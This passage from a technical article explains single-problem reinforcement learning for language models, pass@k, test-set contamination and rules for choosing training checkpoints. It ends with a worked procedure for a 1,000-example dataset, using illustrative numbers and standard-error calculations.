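Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and this part of the training has no effect. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning keeps making the same reference text more probable even after the model can solve the problem.

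Wang and colleagues found that training on a single problem could help a model about as much as training on a set of 1,209. The best single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score across six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%, and the full set raised it to 35.9%. On MATH500, the model scored 73.6% with either, and 72.8% with another single problem, about wind pressure on a sail. It overfitted to the sail problem only after about 1,400 training steps, by which time it had generated 1.4 million answers.

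The model could already solve the sail problem before training. It gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, which is more accurate than the dataset's listed answer of 12.8. Wang and colleagues also tested a reward for giving an answer in the expected format, whether or not it was correct. This reward alone raised the model's MATH500 score to 65.4%, achieving about four fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the sail problem. Across all six tests, it achieved about two thirds of the gain, so learning to use the expected format accounted for much of the improvement.

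Other models benefited less. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. A model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions began to decline after about 100 steps on the one problem, but it kept improving for longer with four or sixteen problems. New answers delay overfitting, but varied problems are still needed.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended the approach and found that training on a single mathematics problem improved results in other subjects too. *ReSI-Math* (2026) cites a further extension, in which Fu and colleagues used on-policy distillation and got much of the benefit of the full dataset from a single question. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions on them.

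### What the model already knew

The main objection is that training on one problem works only if the model already has most of the skill. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics and SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The table shows the results of training on one selected problem or on the full set for that subject.

| Model and test | Before training | One problem | Full set |
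|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Wu and colleagues measured existing skill by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

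If two of 16 answers are right, for example, pass@8 is 77%. One-problem training worked where this measure was high.

The selected logic puzzle was a poor test because the models never solved it before training and so got no useful reward. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two others, one that Qwen had solved once in 16 attempts and one that it had solved five times in 16. The models soon learned to solve them and improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

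Some of the gain in mathematics may also come from test questions that appeared in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly when given only the first 60% of each question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that reinforcement learning with uninformative rewards led Qwen models to produce memorised answers, but found no such signs in Llama or OLMo.

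Memorised test questions do not explain every case. Wu and colleagues found no sign that Qwen2.5-7B had seen one category of reasoning problems, yet training on the single logic puzzle raised its score on that category from 27.2% to 69.2%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B through ordinary reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but before training it had already solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

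Reinforcement learning can also make a few demonstrations more useful. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, combined 128 worked solutions with about 46,000 problems that had only final answers. Over 600 steps, the model saw every worked solution 600 times. To limit overfitting, they multiplied the gradient for each one by a weight proportional to

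$$\sigma\bigl(\beta(r^{-}-r^{+})\bigr)$$

Here *r*⁺ is how much the log-probability of the worked solution has risen since the start, *r*⁻ is the same rise for the model's own answer, β is a positive constant and σ converts the difference between the two rises to a number between 0 and 1. As the worked solution becomes more probable relative to the model's answer, the solution's weight shrinks. Yan and colleagues report that the method matched some methods that used the full set of worked solutions, but it still requires many problems with checkable answers.

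### Comparing stopping rules

| Choose the checkpoint with | Best suited to | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest held-out loss | Reliable probabilities, or later reinforcement learning | Stopping while accuracy is still improving |
| The highest held-out task accuracy | A model with one well-defined task | Overconfidence, less varied answers and damage to other abilities |
| Training-token accuracy near 100% | Long worked solutions | Memorisation that does not help with new examples |
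| No large drop on general tests | A model with several uses | Poor performance on the target task |

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended training too early for InstructGPT and LIMA. Using task accuracy to decide when to stop avoids that mistake, but accuracy can fail to reveal the side effects that Ruan and colleagues found after ten epochs.

Training-token accuracy is attractive when data is scarce because it requires no held-out examples. But Kopiczko and colleagues' Qwen3-4B had passed its best performance by the time its training-token accuracy neared 100%. Waiting for near-100% accuracy is especially risky when the examples contain unfamiliar facts, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. A general test cannot replace any of these measures, since a model that has learned nothing from fine-tuning would pass it.

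None of these rules would have detected the fragility of Sheikh's drilled model, which appeared only when training resumed. If a model will be trained again, a short trial of that later training is the best check. Using a new correct solution each time a problem repeats, or varying the wording of repeated facts, also helps.

### A procedure for 1,000 examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They group near-duplicates together, then split the groups so that about 800 problems are used for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final test. Before fine-tuning, the model attempts each validation problem several times. If it sometimes succeeds, repeating the training examples is more likely to help. The developer also records the model's score on a general test of instruction-following.

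The developer next tries three learning rates in runs of two epochs and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Loss works well for comparing these runs because they have the same length and data. With batches of 16, an epoch takes 50 updates.

The developer then trains separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, each with a learning rate that decays by the end of its run. This takes 1,550 updates in total. These results are invented for illustration:

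| Epochs | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Training-token accuracy | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 58% | 74% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 76% | 85% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 82% | 92% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 84% | 98% | 65% |
| 16 | 1.20 | 83% | 100% | 58% |

Loss is lowest after two epochs, accuracy is highest after eight, and training-token accuracy is highest after 16. If the developer has decided beforehand to accept a drop of at most five points on the general test, that limit rules out the eight- and 16-epoch runs. The four-epoch model is then the most accurate one left.

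The small validation set makes the differences in accuracy uncertain. For accuracy *p* on *n* problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy on 100 held-out problems, the standard error is 4 points, so a 95% range runs from about 72% to 88%. Using 400 problems would halve the standard error but leave far fewer for training. Sampling several answers per problem reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which problems happen to be in the set.

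Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise. If one model solves *b* problems that the other misses and misses *c* that the other solves, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the eight-epoch model solves seven problems that the four-epoch model misses, and the four-epoch model solves five that the eight-epoch model misses. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, so there is little evidence that stopping at four epochs lowers accuracy. If the four-epoch model gains nine problems over the two-epoch model and loses three, its lead is 6 points with a standard error of 3.4. This is moderate evidence that the four-epoch model is better, and repeating both runs with a different random order would strengthen or weaken it.

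If every accurate model fails the general test, the developer can lower the learning rate or replace a quarter of each batch with general instructions. The developer can also merge an early and a late checkpoint, or reduce the weight of tokens the model already predicts well. The new runs need the same validation checks.

The developer uses the 100 test problems only after choosing a model. The chosen model's validation score is probably a little too high, because the developer picked the model partly for that score. If the model solves 79 of the test problems, its accuracy on similar new problems is probably between 71% and 87%.
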